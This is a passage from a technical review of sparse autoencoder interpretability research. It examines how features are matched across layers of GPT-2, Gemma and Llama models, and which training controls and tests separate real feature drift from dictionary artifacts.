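The descriptions are also a weak point. In GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues found a latent at layer 0 that Neuronpedia described as being about padding or cushioning, and one at layer 1 described as being about objects with flat surfaces. Their activations had a correlation of 0.99, and the layer-0 latent fired on the words "pad" and "pads". A judge who saw only the descriptions would have called them different. GPT-3.5 wrote those descriptions. GPT-4o wrote the ones for Gemma, which may be better, but Balagansky and colleagues suspect that early latents are harder to describe. Matched latents in their early layers fired together some of the time,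 even where almost no pair had the same description.

### What passes through GPT-2

Balcells and colleagues compared firing patterns over 10 million tokens. They count a latent as *passing through* if its correlation with at least one latent at the next layer is 0.95 or more. One latent that fires on "panic" passes through every layer from 0 to 5. But by this rule, more than half of the latents disappear at each layer and more than half are new, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. They suggest that early layers build up features for later use and that the model then drops them.

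A correlation of 0.95 is a demanding threshold. If absorption stops a rare latent from firing in a tenth of its cases, the correlation falls to about 0.95. Ordinary noise can also lower it. If each layer's latent correlates with the true feature at 0.98 and the errors are independent, the two latents correlate at 0.96 and the feature is counted as passing through. If each correlates with the true feature at 0.96, the two latents correlate at 0.92, so one feature is counted as disappearing and another as appearing. A slight loss of accuracy in the later SAEs could therefore produce a large rise in turnover, and these SAEs did become less accurate with depth. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 became more stable across seeds with depth, so it isn't clear that noise explains the trend.

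A person set the threshold in an informal experiment, judging whether pairs of GPT-3.5 descriptions were equivalent and raising or lowering the threshold accordingly. Wrong descriptions make matching latents look unrelated, which would push the threshold up. A latent for long number sequences and one for phone numbers have a correlation of 0.82, but the rule counts them as one feature lost and another gained.

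Balcells and colleagues checked whether the later SAEs had left lost features in their reconstruction error by measuring how much of that error lay along each lost latent's direction. They found no sign of the features there. But they ran this test on a different set of latents, those for which no next-layer latent fires mostly in the same places (necessity below 0.4 for every candidate). If a feature splits, each child fires only where the parent fired, so the child's necessity is 1 and the parent is excluded from the test.

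The test can also miss features that the later dictionary represents with broader latents. Suppose one layer has the blue-square latent from the section on dictionary size, and the next layer's dictionary has one latent for blue and one for squares. If only a third of blue things are squares and only a third of squares are blue, the necessity is one third for both broader latents. The test then counts the blue-square latent as lost, even though the two broader latents reconstruct it fully and leave nothing in the error. Balcells and colleagues accept that the missing features may have split or merged. Their result makes it less likely that the later SAEs left those features out altogether.

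### Specialisation and logic gates

Balcells and colleagues found that some latents have more specific counterparts in later layers. One latent at layer 2 fires on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while a related latent at layer 4 fires on evidence in court. Similarly, a latent for "special" at layer 5 leads to one at layer 7 for "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officers.

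The model could really be doing this. Attention in the layers between can bring in words such as "trial", so the stream at layer 4 may distinguish kinds of evidence that it didn't distinguish at layer 2. But feature splitting in the SAE would produce the same pattern. Balcells and colleagues note that some general latents lead to several specialised ones that fire in mutually exclusive contexts, which is also what Dorrell's condition predicts for a dictionary that has split a general feature. The two SAEs have the same width but different L0, so one may have split the feature while the other didn't. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the activations at layer 2 already separate legal from scientific evidence, which can't be determined from the correlations between latents. Balcells and colleagues say they have no theory of how specialisation happens.

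They also describe latents that resemble logic gates. A layer-2 latent for Estonia resembles an AND gate because it fires almost only when two layer-1 latents both fire, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia. A layer-2 latent for "currently" resembles an OR gate because it almost always fires when either of two layer-1 latents about current events does. In these examples, the necessity or sufficiency was at least 0.999.

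However, each of these scores tests only one of the two conditions that define a gate. High necessity means that both earlier latents are active in at least 99.8% of the Estonia latent's firings. An AND gate must also fire whenever both inputs are active, but necessity doesn't test this. Similarly, high sufficiency doesn't show that the "currently" latent stays off when both inputs are off.

Feature splitting can make a later latent look like an AND or OR of earlier ones even when the model computes nothing new between the layers. If layer 1 has two latents for "currently" in different contexts and layer 2 has one for the word in any context, the later latent looks like an OR of the earlier two. If layer 2 has a narrow latent for a case that two broader layer-1 latents both cover, it looks like an AND. Some reported gates may well be real, since a model has to combine features somewhere,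 but the pattern alone is weak evidence of a gate.

Balcells and colleagues also removed individual latents from the residual stream and measured the change in latents at the next layer. The change tended to be larger for pairs with higher similarity scores, so the links are at least partly causal. This doesn't distinguish specialisation from splitting either, because removing a direction weakens every later latent that depends on it, whether that latent is the same feature, one part of a split or something the model newly computed.

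They add that latents that pass through take up room in every dictionary without contributing new information. An SAE that spans several layers, such as the one Lawson and colleagues trained, can avoid this repetition.

### Features that come from nowhere

To trace where each latent in the residual stream after a layer came from, Laptev and colleagues find the latent with the nearest decoder direction in each of three other dictionaries: those for the stream before the layer, the attention block's output and the feed-forward block's output. Then they check which of these three matches fire on the same token. If only the feed-forward match fires, for example, the original latent probably represents something that the feed-forward block has just added. If none of them fires, they label the original latent "From nowhere".

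Laptev and colleagues applied this classification to every active latent on about 5,000 tokens from four datasets, including general web text and Python code. "From nowhere" was the largest group. The mix of groups varied most in layers 0 to 5 and was fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share of latents came from the previous stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the feed-forward block. They conclude that the last layers form fewer new features.

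Splitting in the *earlier* dictionary can make an old feature look new. Suppose the later dictionary has one latent for birds, and the earlier one has three latents for three equally common kinds of bird. The rule allows only one predecessor, so the bird latent is matched to just one of the three, which is inactive on two thirds of the bird tokens. On those tokens the bird latent appears to have no source, or to come from the feed-forward block if its predecessor there fires. Absorption can have the same effect on a smaller scale. A general latent for words starting with S would lack a predecessor on "short" if a more specific latent in the earlier dictionary had absorbed that word.

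Several of Laptev and colleagues' results suggest that this happens quite often. When they looked at the five nearest predecessors instead of one, they found many more latents that seemed to come from both the stream and a block. The same latent could also fall into different groups on different tokens. After they removed the matched predecessors from the stream, in many cases a latent was about as likely to stay active as to switch off, so something else was supporting it. They acknowledge that the method misses some causal links and that "From nowhere" may partly reflect matching errors.

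Whether a feature counts as new or modified also depends on the threshold. In a chain of latents about particle physics, the latent at layer 7 has a cosine of 0.82 with one from the feed-forward block and only 0.30 with the nearest one in the previous stream, a latent about dark matter. Laptev and colleagues interpret this as an existing feature that the block modified. But in a different experiment, they ended a chain wherever its cosine with the previous layer fell below 0.5. By that rule, the feature would begin at layer 7 and again at layer 17, where the cosine is 0.48.

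The unsettled region of layers 0 to 5 ends about where the L0s in the first row of the table even out. If both teams used the same SAEs, uneven L0 might partly explain the unsettled region. But Laptev and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Llama Scope, with the first boundary at layer 8. Those SAEs were trained with TopK, so uneven L0 is a less likely cause there.

### How much the first layers change

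Some of the mismatch between early layers is real. Cho and colleagues counted latents in neighbouring layers as a match if their decoder cosine was at least 0.3, which is a very lenient threshold. In GPT-2, 86.8% of the latents at layer 0 still have no match at layer 1, compared with only 16.0% from layer 1 to layer 2.

Because the threshold is so low, a match is poor evidence that a feature persisted, but a failure to match is fairly good evidence that it changed. Latents with nearly any of the distortions worked out in earlier sections would still match. For example, a child latent whose specific part is twice as strong as its general part has a cosine of 0.45 with its parent, and two latents that each mix in ten different neighbours have a cosine of 0.60. Seed noise also looks too small to explain the failures. At layer 4, the least stable layer of GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues measured,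 about 22% of latents were unstable even at a threshold of 0.7, although nobody seems to have measured this at layer 0. However, a layer-1 dictionary might lack latents for many rare words, which would also cause failures to match.

Cho and colleagues also measured how closely the 50 main dimensions of each layer's decoder align with those of the neighbouring layer's, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). This measure doesn't depend on individual latents.

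| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Average from layer 5 on | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Two random sets of 50 dimensions | about 0.22 | about 0.13 |

The last row is calculated from the size of each model's vectors (768 numbers in GPT-2 and 2,304 in Gemma) and isn't in the study. By this calculation, GPT-2's first step is barely above chance, so the break there is very sharp. Gemma's first step is less of an exception.

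The layer numbers are slightly misleading here because the GPT-2 SAE for layer 0 reads the stream *before* the first block, as Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page shows. At that point the stream contains only the token and its position. The first step in GPT-2 therefore compares the raw input with the output of the first block, so a difference is expected. The lack of context at layer 0 also helps explain why 91% of the GPT-2 latents that Cho and colleagues classify as responding to a single word are at that layer.

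Gemma Scope SAEs read the output of each layer, so the step from layer 0 to layer 1 covers Gemma's second block. In GPT-2, the step from layer 1 to layer 2 covers the second block. The two models differ greatly at this block, where 82.8% of latents have no match in Gemma, compared with 16.0% in GPT-2. Cho and colleagues say the Gemma figure confirms the GPT-2 pattern, but although both models show a large early change, it occurs at different blocks. Uneven L0 is unlikely to explain the change in Gemma, at least if Cho and colleagues used the same SAEs as Balagansky and colleagues, which had L0s of 102 and 108 at layers 0 and 1.

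The GPT-2 result can be right even though Balcells and colleagues traced the "panic" latent from layer 0 to layer 1 in the same dictionaries with a correlation of 0.97, because a latent can keep firing on the same tokens while its direction changes. Suppose the first block always adds the same vector to the token "panic", perpendicular to the original one and $r$ times as long. The latent at layer 1 then fires on the same tokens as before, but its cosine with the old direction is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which falls below 0.3 once $r$ exceeds 3.2, even though the original vector is still in the residual stream. Neither study measured whether the first block adds vectors this long, which could be done without an SAE.

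On Gemma, the three studies that use the same collection differ on where the early phase ends. Matches by description are missing until about layer 10, predecessors are unsettled until about layer 5, and there are few failures on the lenient cosine test after the first two or three steps (less than 5% in the later layers). These can't all be boundaries in the model. The change in the first steps has the best support, because it is large even by a lenient standard. The evidence that features keep being replaced up to layer 10 is much weaker, because it depends on descriptions and the matching performed worse than no matching at all in the lower layers.

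In later layers, matches improve with depth in Gemma but worsen in GPT-2. Cho and colleagues report that 84% of GPT-2 latents persist from layer 1 to layer 2, but only 60–70% persist at later steps. Balcells and colleagues also found higher turnover in GPT-2's later layers. The two teams used different matching rules, so the rule alone probably doesn't cause the GPT-2 trend. But they used the same dictionaries, and the rise in L0 with depth could affect both results.

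Cho and colleagues also report that single-word latents persist better than others between layers 0 and 1. Their similarity to the next layer was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other latents. These features may be more stable in the model, but a single-word latent also has few subcases to split into, so two dictionaries are more likely to contain matching versions of it.

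### When the SAE family changes the causal result

One way to avoid matching is to remove a latent and measure the change in the model's output. Cho and colleagues did this for single-word latents, whose expected effect is clear. They subtracted the latent's contribution from the stream and measured how far the model's score for that word fell. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, the score fell significantly more than when they removed a random latent of similar strength.

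The size of the effect varied with the SAEs used. With Llama Scope, the word's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value in 96–98% of cases, so other latents or directions seemed to supply the same information. With Gemma Scope, the figure was 62–71% in the two Gemma 2 models and 91% in Gemma 3 1B. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the SAE family, but they ran Llama Scope only on Llama-type models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models.

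Their comparisons within a single model are more convincing. In 627 pairs of latents from two Gemma models, a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE had a latent for the same word at the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK latent changed the word's rank by 278 places, and removing the Gemma Scope latent changed it by 196. The effect on later layers was almost twice as large with BatchTopK. The activation function probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because JumpReLU latents had a larger effect than TopK ones in a more closely controlled comparison at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. Other differences, such as training data, width and training method, may also contribute.

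L0 also affected the average drop in the word's score for TopK SAEs. Among those of equal width at that layer, the drop shrank from 0.152 to 0.036 as $k$ rose from 25 to 100. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend between L0s of 14 and 95. A TopK feature can therefore look about a quarter as important at one layer as at another just because more latents are active there. A natural explanation is that several latents share the word's direction when more can fire, so removing one leaves the others in place.

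The effect also grew with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 13 times as large in the last quarter of layers as in the first with Gemma Scope, and 30 times with BatchTopK. This increase is far larger than the fourfold effect of $k$ and appears in both SAE families, so it probably reflects the model. Latents in late layers are closer to the output, with fewer layers after them that could compensate.

Agreement between the two families also depended on the type of word. Removing the latent affected nearly the same number of later layers in 93% of pairs for terms from code and mathematics, but in only 29% for function words. At layer 22, both SAEs have a latent for the "al" in "et al.", but removing it lowered the word's score by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other.

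## Which controls separate real drift from an artifact?

Training the SAEs at both layers with the same settings removes some false differences. Others remain because the layers themselves differ, and researchers can find those only by testing the trained SAEs.

### What to hold equal

| Setting | How to match it | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Train the same number of latents at each layer | How many features the layer contains |
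| Dead latents | Count the latents that never fire on a shared sample of text | Which features the live latents cover |
| L0 | Measure it on the text used for matching | How many features are active on a token |
| Activation function | Use one design, with no conversion after training | How well the design suits each layer |
| Input normalisation | Divide each layer's activations by one recorded factor | The relative strength of a feature that doesn't grow with the stream |
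| Training tokens | Use the same text and the same amount of it | How close each SAE is to convergence |

Dead latents make the nominal width misleading, as with the GPT-2 SAEs at layers 2 and 6 discussed earlier. The count of dead latents also depends on the sample. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, measured firing rates over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has a 13% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, so it could easily be counted as dead at one layer and live at the other.

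Reconstruction error also depends on the text. Lieberum and colleagues found that error is near zero at the beginning of a sequence and rises quickly over the first few tokens. Their SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on multilingual parliamentary records. L0 and error should therefore be measured on the same sequences at both layers.

SAEs trained on the same number of tokens may not have converged equally. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* were trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors for one to three epochs, and the larger dictionaries took longer to converge. An SAE may also need more text if its layer has more rare features than the neighbouring one. The easiest check is to train both SAEs for longer and see whether the matches change.

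The activation function can make latents seem to be missing. The public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were trained as TopK SAEs and then converted to JumpReLU. Cho and colleagues used activations to search these SAEs for latents that respond to a single word. They found almost none, which they attribute to the conversion. When they instead compared decoder directions with the model's word vectors, they found 2,872 such latents across the 32 layers, all of which fired on the expected word at least once. If only one of two layers had a converted SAE, comparing them with the activation search would have made almost all single-word latents seem to be missing from that layer.

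Sometimes no matched SAE exists. Laptev and colleagues could not compare the directions in Gemma Scope's attention and residual-stream SAEs, because the attention SAEs take vectors of 2,048 numbers as input and the residual-stream SAEs take vectors of 2,304. They trained their own attention SAEs with the same procedure. Few latents then seemed to come from attention, and the researchers acknowledge that their training could be the reason. A similar pattern in the Llama SAEs makes that explanation less likely.

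### Why equal λ is not a control

The same sparsity coefficient acts more weakly on longer vectors, as an earlier section showed. Lieberum and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the activations at each layer by a fixed number, so that the average squared length is 1. The JumpReLU cutoff of $\sqrt{\lambda}$ from the section on shrinkage then corresponds to a fraction $\lambda$ of the average squared length. With $\lambda = 0.0006$, a feature has to supply at least 0.06% of the average squared length before a latent for it lowers the loss.

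However, the number of features above that cutoff still depends on the layer. The mean activation can also shift the cutoff. Suppose a share $m$ of the average squared length comes from a constant vector, which the SAE's constant term can represent for free. The latents then have to reconstruct only the remaining $1-m$. Rescaling this remainder to length 1 gives an effective coefficient of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\lambda}{1-m}.$$

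If $m$ is 0.2 at layer A and 0.6 at layer B, the penalty is twice as strong at B, even though both layers have the same $\lambda$ and normalisation. Dividing by the variance instead of the mean squared length would fix this, but it wouldn't equalise the number of features above the cutoff.

Using the same $\lambda$ works better within a layer than across layers. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000 all had an L0 near 50 when trained with $\lambda = 0.0006$.

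### Width, L0 and error cannot all be equal

An SAE's width and L0 largely determine its reconstruction error once the layer, design and training text are fixed. SAEs with the same width and L0 at two different layers will therefore have equal error only if the layers are equally hard to reconstruct. In the GPT-2 SAEs with 24,576 latents, L0 was about six times as high at layer 9 as at layer 0, yet the layer-9 SAE explained less of the variance. Raising L0 at layer 9 to match the error would widen the gap in L0.

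Suppose that error at a fixed width is $c/\sqrt{L_0}$, and that $c$ is twice as large at layer B as at layer A. Layer B then needs four times as many active latents to reach the same error. Widening B's dictionary could also reduce its error, since Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0, but it makes more feature splitting likely.

Whether two SAEs have "equal error" also depends on how error is measured. Squared error depends on the length of the vectors, unlike the unexplained share of the variance, and neither measures how much the error harms the model's predictions. In Gemma Scope, SAEs for the residual stream, attention blocks and MLP blocks left roughly similar shares of variance unexplained, but the residual-stream SAEs harmed predictions more.

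It is usually best to match L0 and width across SAEs and report the difference in reconstruction error. That difference can hide a feature, but researchers can look for the feature in the reconstruction residual. Differences in L0 or width change the latents themselves, which is harder to correct for.

### Equal L0 or each layer's best L0

The case for equal L0 is largely practical. L0 is easy to measure, and matching it removes several known effects of the number of active latents, such as the lower seed stability of TopK SAEs at higher $k$. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their benchmark scores correlate strongly with sparsity. They recommend training several SAEs with L0s between 20 and 200, so that a change in sparsity isn't mistaken for a better method.

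But equal L0 leaves the fit to each layer uncontrolled, so the latents may be clean at one layer and mixed at the other.

Giving each layer its own best L0 addresses that problem but brings back the effects that equal L0 removed. The best L0 also has to be estimated, and different methods can disagree. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the decoder pairwise cosine measure described earlier indicated an L0 of at least 200, while the first-letter test indicated values below 100. A researcher who tunes L0 at each layer could unintentionally choose values that make the features look stable, so the criterion for choosing L0 should be fixed before matching starts.

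Three comparisons can separate these problems. Suppose the best estimates are 100 at A and 200 at B.

| L0 at A | L0 at B | Likely cause if the feature turns only here |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Too few active latents at B |
| 200 | 200 | Too many active latents at A |
| 100 | 200 | The difference in L0 itself |

A turn that appears in all three is a much better candidate for real drift. If there is time for only one comparison, the higher shared L0 is probably safer, because in the toy experiments an L0 that was too high did less damage than one that was too low. This preference is fairly weak, since the evidence comes from synthetic data and the spelling test on real SAEs suggests the opposite.

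### What the public collections hold equal

Gemma Scope keeps most training settings the same across layers, but not L0. Lieberum and colleagues used the same JumpReLU design, learning rate, batch size and normalisation rule at every layer. They also trained all SAEs of a given width on the same number of tokens: 4 billion for 16,384 latents, 16 billion for about a million, and 8 billion for the widths in between. They varied $\lambda$ and released several SAEs per layer with different L0s, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs. A researcher who takes one SAE from each layer without checking L0 can therefore end up with values as uneven as the 141 and 59 at layers 2 and 3 in the SAE Match study.

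It is easy to compare layers using SAEs of the same width, but harder to repeat the comparison at other widths. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, only SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents cover all 26 layers. For the 9B model, only those with about 16,000 and 131,000 cover every layer. The full series of widths, made for studying feature splitting, exists at one middle layer of each model. Layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model also have SAEs with a million latents, but these were trained on four times as much text as the smallest SAEs, so comparing the two changes both width and training length.

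He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the 256 SAEs in *Llama Scope* on the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. They used a modified TopK design, then converted the SAEs to JumpReLU. TopK makes L0 easy to equalise because the researcher sets it directly, but JumpReLU replaces the fixed number of active latents with thresholds. L0 can then vary with the layer and the text, so it needs to be measured again on the converted SAEs.

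*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Training also used a version of the Matryoshka loss, so differences from Gemma Scope may come from the SAE design as well as the model. The SAEs recommended for general use have L0s of about 30 to 60, so L0 can still differ twofold between layers.

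The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes one set of SAEs for the 4B chat model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. Those layers are too far apart for tracing a feature step by step, so the all-layer SAEs are better suited to that.

### Varying the settings on purpose

Even with well-matched SAEs, one pair of dictionaries can't show whether another reasonable choice of width or L0 would have reversed the result. The most thorough check is a grid of widths and L0s. Three of each gives nine dictionaries per layer and 81 pairs between two layers, and a researcher applies the same matching rule to every pair. If a feature splits only where B's dictionary is wider than A's, width is the likely cause. If it splits in every pair, including those where B's dictionary is narrower, neither width nor L0 is a good explanation, at least within the range tested.

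The 81 results are not independent, because they come from only 18 dictionaries. They can also be consistent but wrong, for example if every SAE in the grid absorbs the same general feature.

No published study seems to have matched latents between two layers across a full grid of widths and L0s. Karvonen and colleagues varied width and L0, but at only one layer per model. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption at many layers with two widths and several L0s, but did not match latents between layers. Balagansky and colleagues varied sparsity on layers 20 and 21 but kept the width fixed.

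A test that takes less compute uses two SAEs on the *same* layer that differ from each other in the same way as the SAEs being compared across layers. If layer A's SAE has an L0 of 60 and layer B's has 140, the researcher finds or trains two SAEs at layer B with L0s of 60 and 140 and matches their features by the usual rule. Both SAEs are trained on the same layer, so any feature that appears to be lost, split or turned between them is an artifact.

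This control adds the effect of unequal settings to the ordinary seed baseline. In the invented example from the section on seeds, 60% of latents matched between layers and the baseline was 75%, so the estimated persistence was 80%. If only 62% of latents match between the two mismatched SAEs, the estimate rises to 97%, and most of the apparent change would come from the difference in settings. The correction relies on the same assumptions as before.

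This test is limited because the same setting can cause different errors at different layers. An L0 of 60 may be about right at A and far too low at B, so the test at B would overstate the error at A. Running the test at both layers gives a range for the error. Treating seeds alike also matters, because a shared initialization can raise the match rate.

Researchers have often compared mismatched SAEs on one layer to study the SAEs themselves. Leask and colleagues, for example, varied the width in GPT-2. None of the four layer-to-layer studies in the previous section used such a comparison to correct its own match rates, although Gemma Scope makes this fairly easy. For the uneven early layers of Gemma 2 2B, one could compare two SAEs at layer 3 with L0s close to 59 and 141.

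### Using one layer's SAE on another layer

One control applies layer A's SAE to activations from both layers, so that a second dictionary can't split the feature or leave it out. If a latent fires on the same tokens at both layers, that is good evidence that the model still has something along the latent's direction at layer B.

Researchers should measure the reconstruction too. Write $U_{A\to B}$ for the share of variance at layer B that A's SAE fails to explain, and $U_{B\to B}$ for the share that B's own SAE fails to explain. The gap

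$$U_{A\to B} - U_{B\to B}$$

estimates how much of layer B requires directions that A's SAE doesn't supply. A small gap makes wholesale change between the layers unlikely. A large gap could come from new features, but also from a changed mean or scale, so it helps to correct the mean and try more than one scaling.

The test can miss features that first appear at B, because A's SAE has no latent for them and an existing latent with a similar direction may fire instead. Absorption in A's SAE can also affect the results at B. If A's latent for words starting with S never fires on "short", it may not fire there at B either, and the two layers will agree because both measurements use the same flawed latent. Repeating the test with the layers swapped helps, since B's SAE has different gaps.

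Two experiments described earlier are partial versions of this test. Dorrell applied a layer-8 SAE to other layers of GPT-2, and Balagansky and colleagues used the old latents' own directions to make predictions for the next layer.

Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar test between two models, using SAEs trained on base Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct activations from its chat version. Putting these reconstructions into the chat model harmed its predictions almost as little as reconstructions from SAEs trained on the chat model did. The base SAEs compared less well on unexplained variance, though. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-word predictions. The same could happen between layers, so both measures are worth reporting.

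A related method starts from layer A's SAE and trains it further on layer B. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues proposed this transfer in 2024 to speed up SAE training. *Group-SAE* (2024) also aims to reduce training compute, but by grouping layers. Transfer is attractive for tracking features because each latent keeps its index. Latent 512 at B began as latent 512 at A, so no matching rule is needed, and the angle between its old and new directions measures how far it moved.

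But starting B's SAE from A's biases the comparison towards finding stable features. Training moves a latent only if this lowers the loss, so B's SAE may keep a split or a mixture that it would not have learned from scratch. A latent that barely moves is therefore weak evidence that the feature is stable, while a large rotation is better evidence of drift, particularly if it also appears when A's SAE is trained starting from B's.

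### Matching a latent to a group

One-to-one comparisons fail when dictionaries divide the same content differently. A researcher can instead ask whether several latents at B jointly reproduce one latent at A:

$$z^A_j \approx \sum_{k\in G} c_k\, z^B_k,$$

where $G$ is a small group of latents and the weights $c_k$ are not negative. One half of the text serves to choose the group and fit the weights, and the other half to test the fit. In the bird example, the three child latents together would pass this test, although none of them would alone. A good fit rules out a simple loss, because B's dictionary still contains everything the old latent responded to.

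The same idea works with directions, but a large group can fit almost any direction. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best weighted sum of ten has a cosine of roughly 0.35 to 0.4 with a given direction, by a rough calculation, compared with about 0.15 for the best single match. The fit therefore needs a baseline, such as how well groups of the same size, chosen by the same procedure, fit random directions.

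If both sides are groups, one can compare the spaces they span. Cho and colleagues do this for the 50 main dimensions of whole dictionaries. Let the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two spaces, each with $m$ dimensions. The alignment is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\theta_i,$$

where the $\cos\theta_i$ are the singular values of $U_A^{\top}U_B$. It is 1 if the spaces coincide, however differently the latents divide them. This is useful for the unstable latents of GPT-2, which vary between seeds but stay in much the same region. The price is that the score can't detect a feature that turns *within* the shared space.

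Neither kind of fit shows that the group has the old latent's role in the model. Laptev and colleagues tested for such a role by removing candidate predecessors of a later latent. Removing the nearest one switched off the later latent much more often than removing one chosen at random from the nearest five, so the order of the candidates is informative. For predecessors in the attention and feed-forward blocks, removing all five worked about as well as removing only the nearest.

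Karvonen and colleagues note that setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if one has found all the latents that represent it. A researcher could test this by removing the whole group at B and checking whether the concept is still readable from the reconstruction. If it is, the group is incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues try sets of 5 to 500 latents, so failing to remove a concept with only three is weak evidence.

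### Following a labelled concept without a dictionary

The tests so far all involve SAEs, but with labelled examples of a concept, researchers can track it directly in the model's activations. They collect texts with and without the concept. At each layer, they average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other to estimate the concept's direction $v$. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to see how well the concept can be read from them.

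A probe's direction depends on the rest of the activations as well as the concept, because training adjusts it to cancel noise. Suppose a concept lies along one axis, and the other variation along that axis has a correlation of 0.5 with variation along a second axis, with equal spread on both. The best linear classifier then subtracts half of the second axis, which rotates the probe 27 degrees away from the concept. If that correlation exists only at layer B, the probe's direction changes between layers even though the concept's direction stays the same. A mean difference avoids this problem, but it includes everything that tends to accompany the label. The probe is therefore better for deciding whether a concept is present, and the mean difference is better for measuring its direction.

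Mean differences also need a baseline for sampling noise. The texts can be split in half, with a direction computed from each half at each layer. A corrected cosine is

$$\frac{\cos\left(v_A^{(1)}, v_B^{(2)}\right)}{\sqrt{\cos\left(v_A^{(1)}, v_A^{(2)}\right)\cos\left(v_B^{(1)}, v_B^{(2)}\right)}},$$

where the numbers in brackets mark the halves. If the two halves agree at 0.8 within layer A and at 0.9 within layer B, a measured cosine of 0.76 between the layers becomes 0.90, so the estimated turn shrinks from 41 degrees to 26. The two layers should use different halves, because quirks of a shared sample persist in the residual stream and raise the cosine.

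Labels also make it possible to locate a loss. Karvonen and colleagues select the one, two or five latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a probe on only those. The same test works at any layer. Suppose accuracy at A is 95% whether the probe reads one latent, five latents or the full activations. Accuracy at B could then look like this:

| One latent | Five latents | Full activations | Likely explanation |
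|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 95% | Several latents at B share the concept |
| 75% | 75% | 95% | B's dictionary lacks it or spreads it over many latents |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | The model represents it less clearly at B |

Only the last row describes a change in the model. Even there, the concept might still be present in a non-linear form or at another token position. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, information about a word's first letter moves to another token position around layer 18.

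This approach covers only concepts that someone has thought to label, which is a serious limit when SAEs are meant to find unexpected ones. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. The closest published example is probably the work of Chanin and colleagues, who trained first-letter probes at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but they used the probes to evaluate the SAEs at each layer. None of the four layer-to-layer studies checked its conclusions with a method that doesn't need a dictionary.

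### A latent that seems to split

The "evidence" latent that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is a good test case. It covers legal, economic and scientific evidence at layer 2, while a related latent at layer 4 covers only legal evidence. Because the two SAEs have different L0, this difference could reflect real drift or an artifact. The outcomes below are hypothetical, since nobody has published these tests for this latent.

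The easiest control to start with is probing the model's activations directly. A researcher collects sentences that contain "evidence", labels each as legal or not, and trains a probe on the activation at that word. At layer 0, these SAEs read the stream before any context has entered it, so a probe that beats chance there must be using something trivial, such as the word's position in the text. If the probe works at layer 4 and fails at layer 2, the model added the legal context in between, and the specialisation is at least partly real.

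If the probe works at both layers, the next control is to compare how strongly each layer represents the legal context. Let $r$ be the size of the legal part relative to the part that all uses of "evidence" share, as in the bird example. If $r$ is 0.3 at layer 2 and 2 at layer 4, the cosine between a legal latent and a general one falls from 0.96 to 0.45, and the model has strengthened an existing distinction. If $r$ is about the same at both layers, the dictionaries are the most likely cause of the apparent drift.

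The next step is to run each layer's SAE on the other layer's activations. If the general latent from layer 2 still fires on every kind of "evidence" at layer 4, the general direction has probably persisted. If the legal latent from layer 4 already picks out legal cases when applied to layer 2, the distinction was present there but the layer 2 SAE had no latent for it. If the legal latent fires on all uses at layer 2 or on none, the result agrees with a probe that fails to separate legal uses at that layer.

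Then the researcher trains several new SAEs at layer 2 with the L0 of the layer-4 SAE, using different seeds. If most of them contain a separate legal latent, the higher L0 is enough to produce the split without any change in the model. If none do, L0 is an unlikely cause. Training SAEs of other widths at both layers would test whether dictionary size matters. A group match checks whether all the "evidence" latents at layer 4 together cover the cases that the layer-2 latent covered.

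| Legal context at layer 2 | General latent at layer 4 | New SAEs at layer 2 | Best-supported verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not readable | Still fires on all uses | No legal latent | The model added context, and the later dictionary merged it with the general feature |
| Not readable | Fires only on legal uses | No legal latent | The model specialised the feature |
| Readable, same strength | Still fires on all uses | Legal latent appears | The split is an artifact of the settings |
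| Readable, but weaker | Still fires on all uses | Legal latent in some seeds | The model strengthened the context, and the SAEs exaggerate the change |

The first row shows what is probably the most common kind of confusion. The model did something new, so the result isn't entirely an artifact, but the general feature never split. For the second row, the group match matters most. If other latents at layer 4 cover the scientific and economic cases, several new directions may have replaced the old one. If none do, the model may have dropped the general feature.

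Some combinations of results should be left undecided. If a legal latent appears at layer 2 but the probe detects no legal context there, that points to a mistake, perhaps too few labelled examples or a latent that responds to something other than its description. More SAEs won't resolve this, so the researcher should reread the sentences on which the latent fires.

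## Does one dictionary for all layers avoid the problem?

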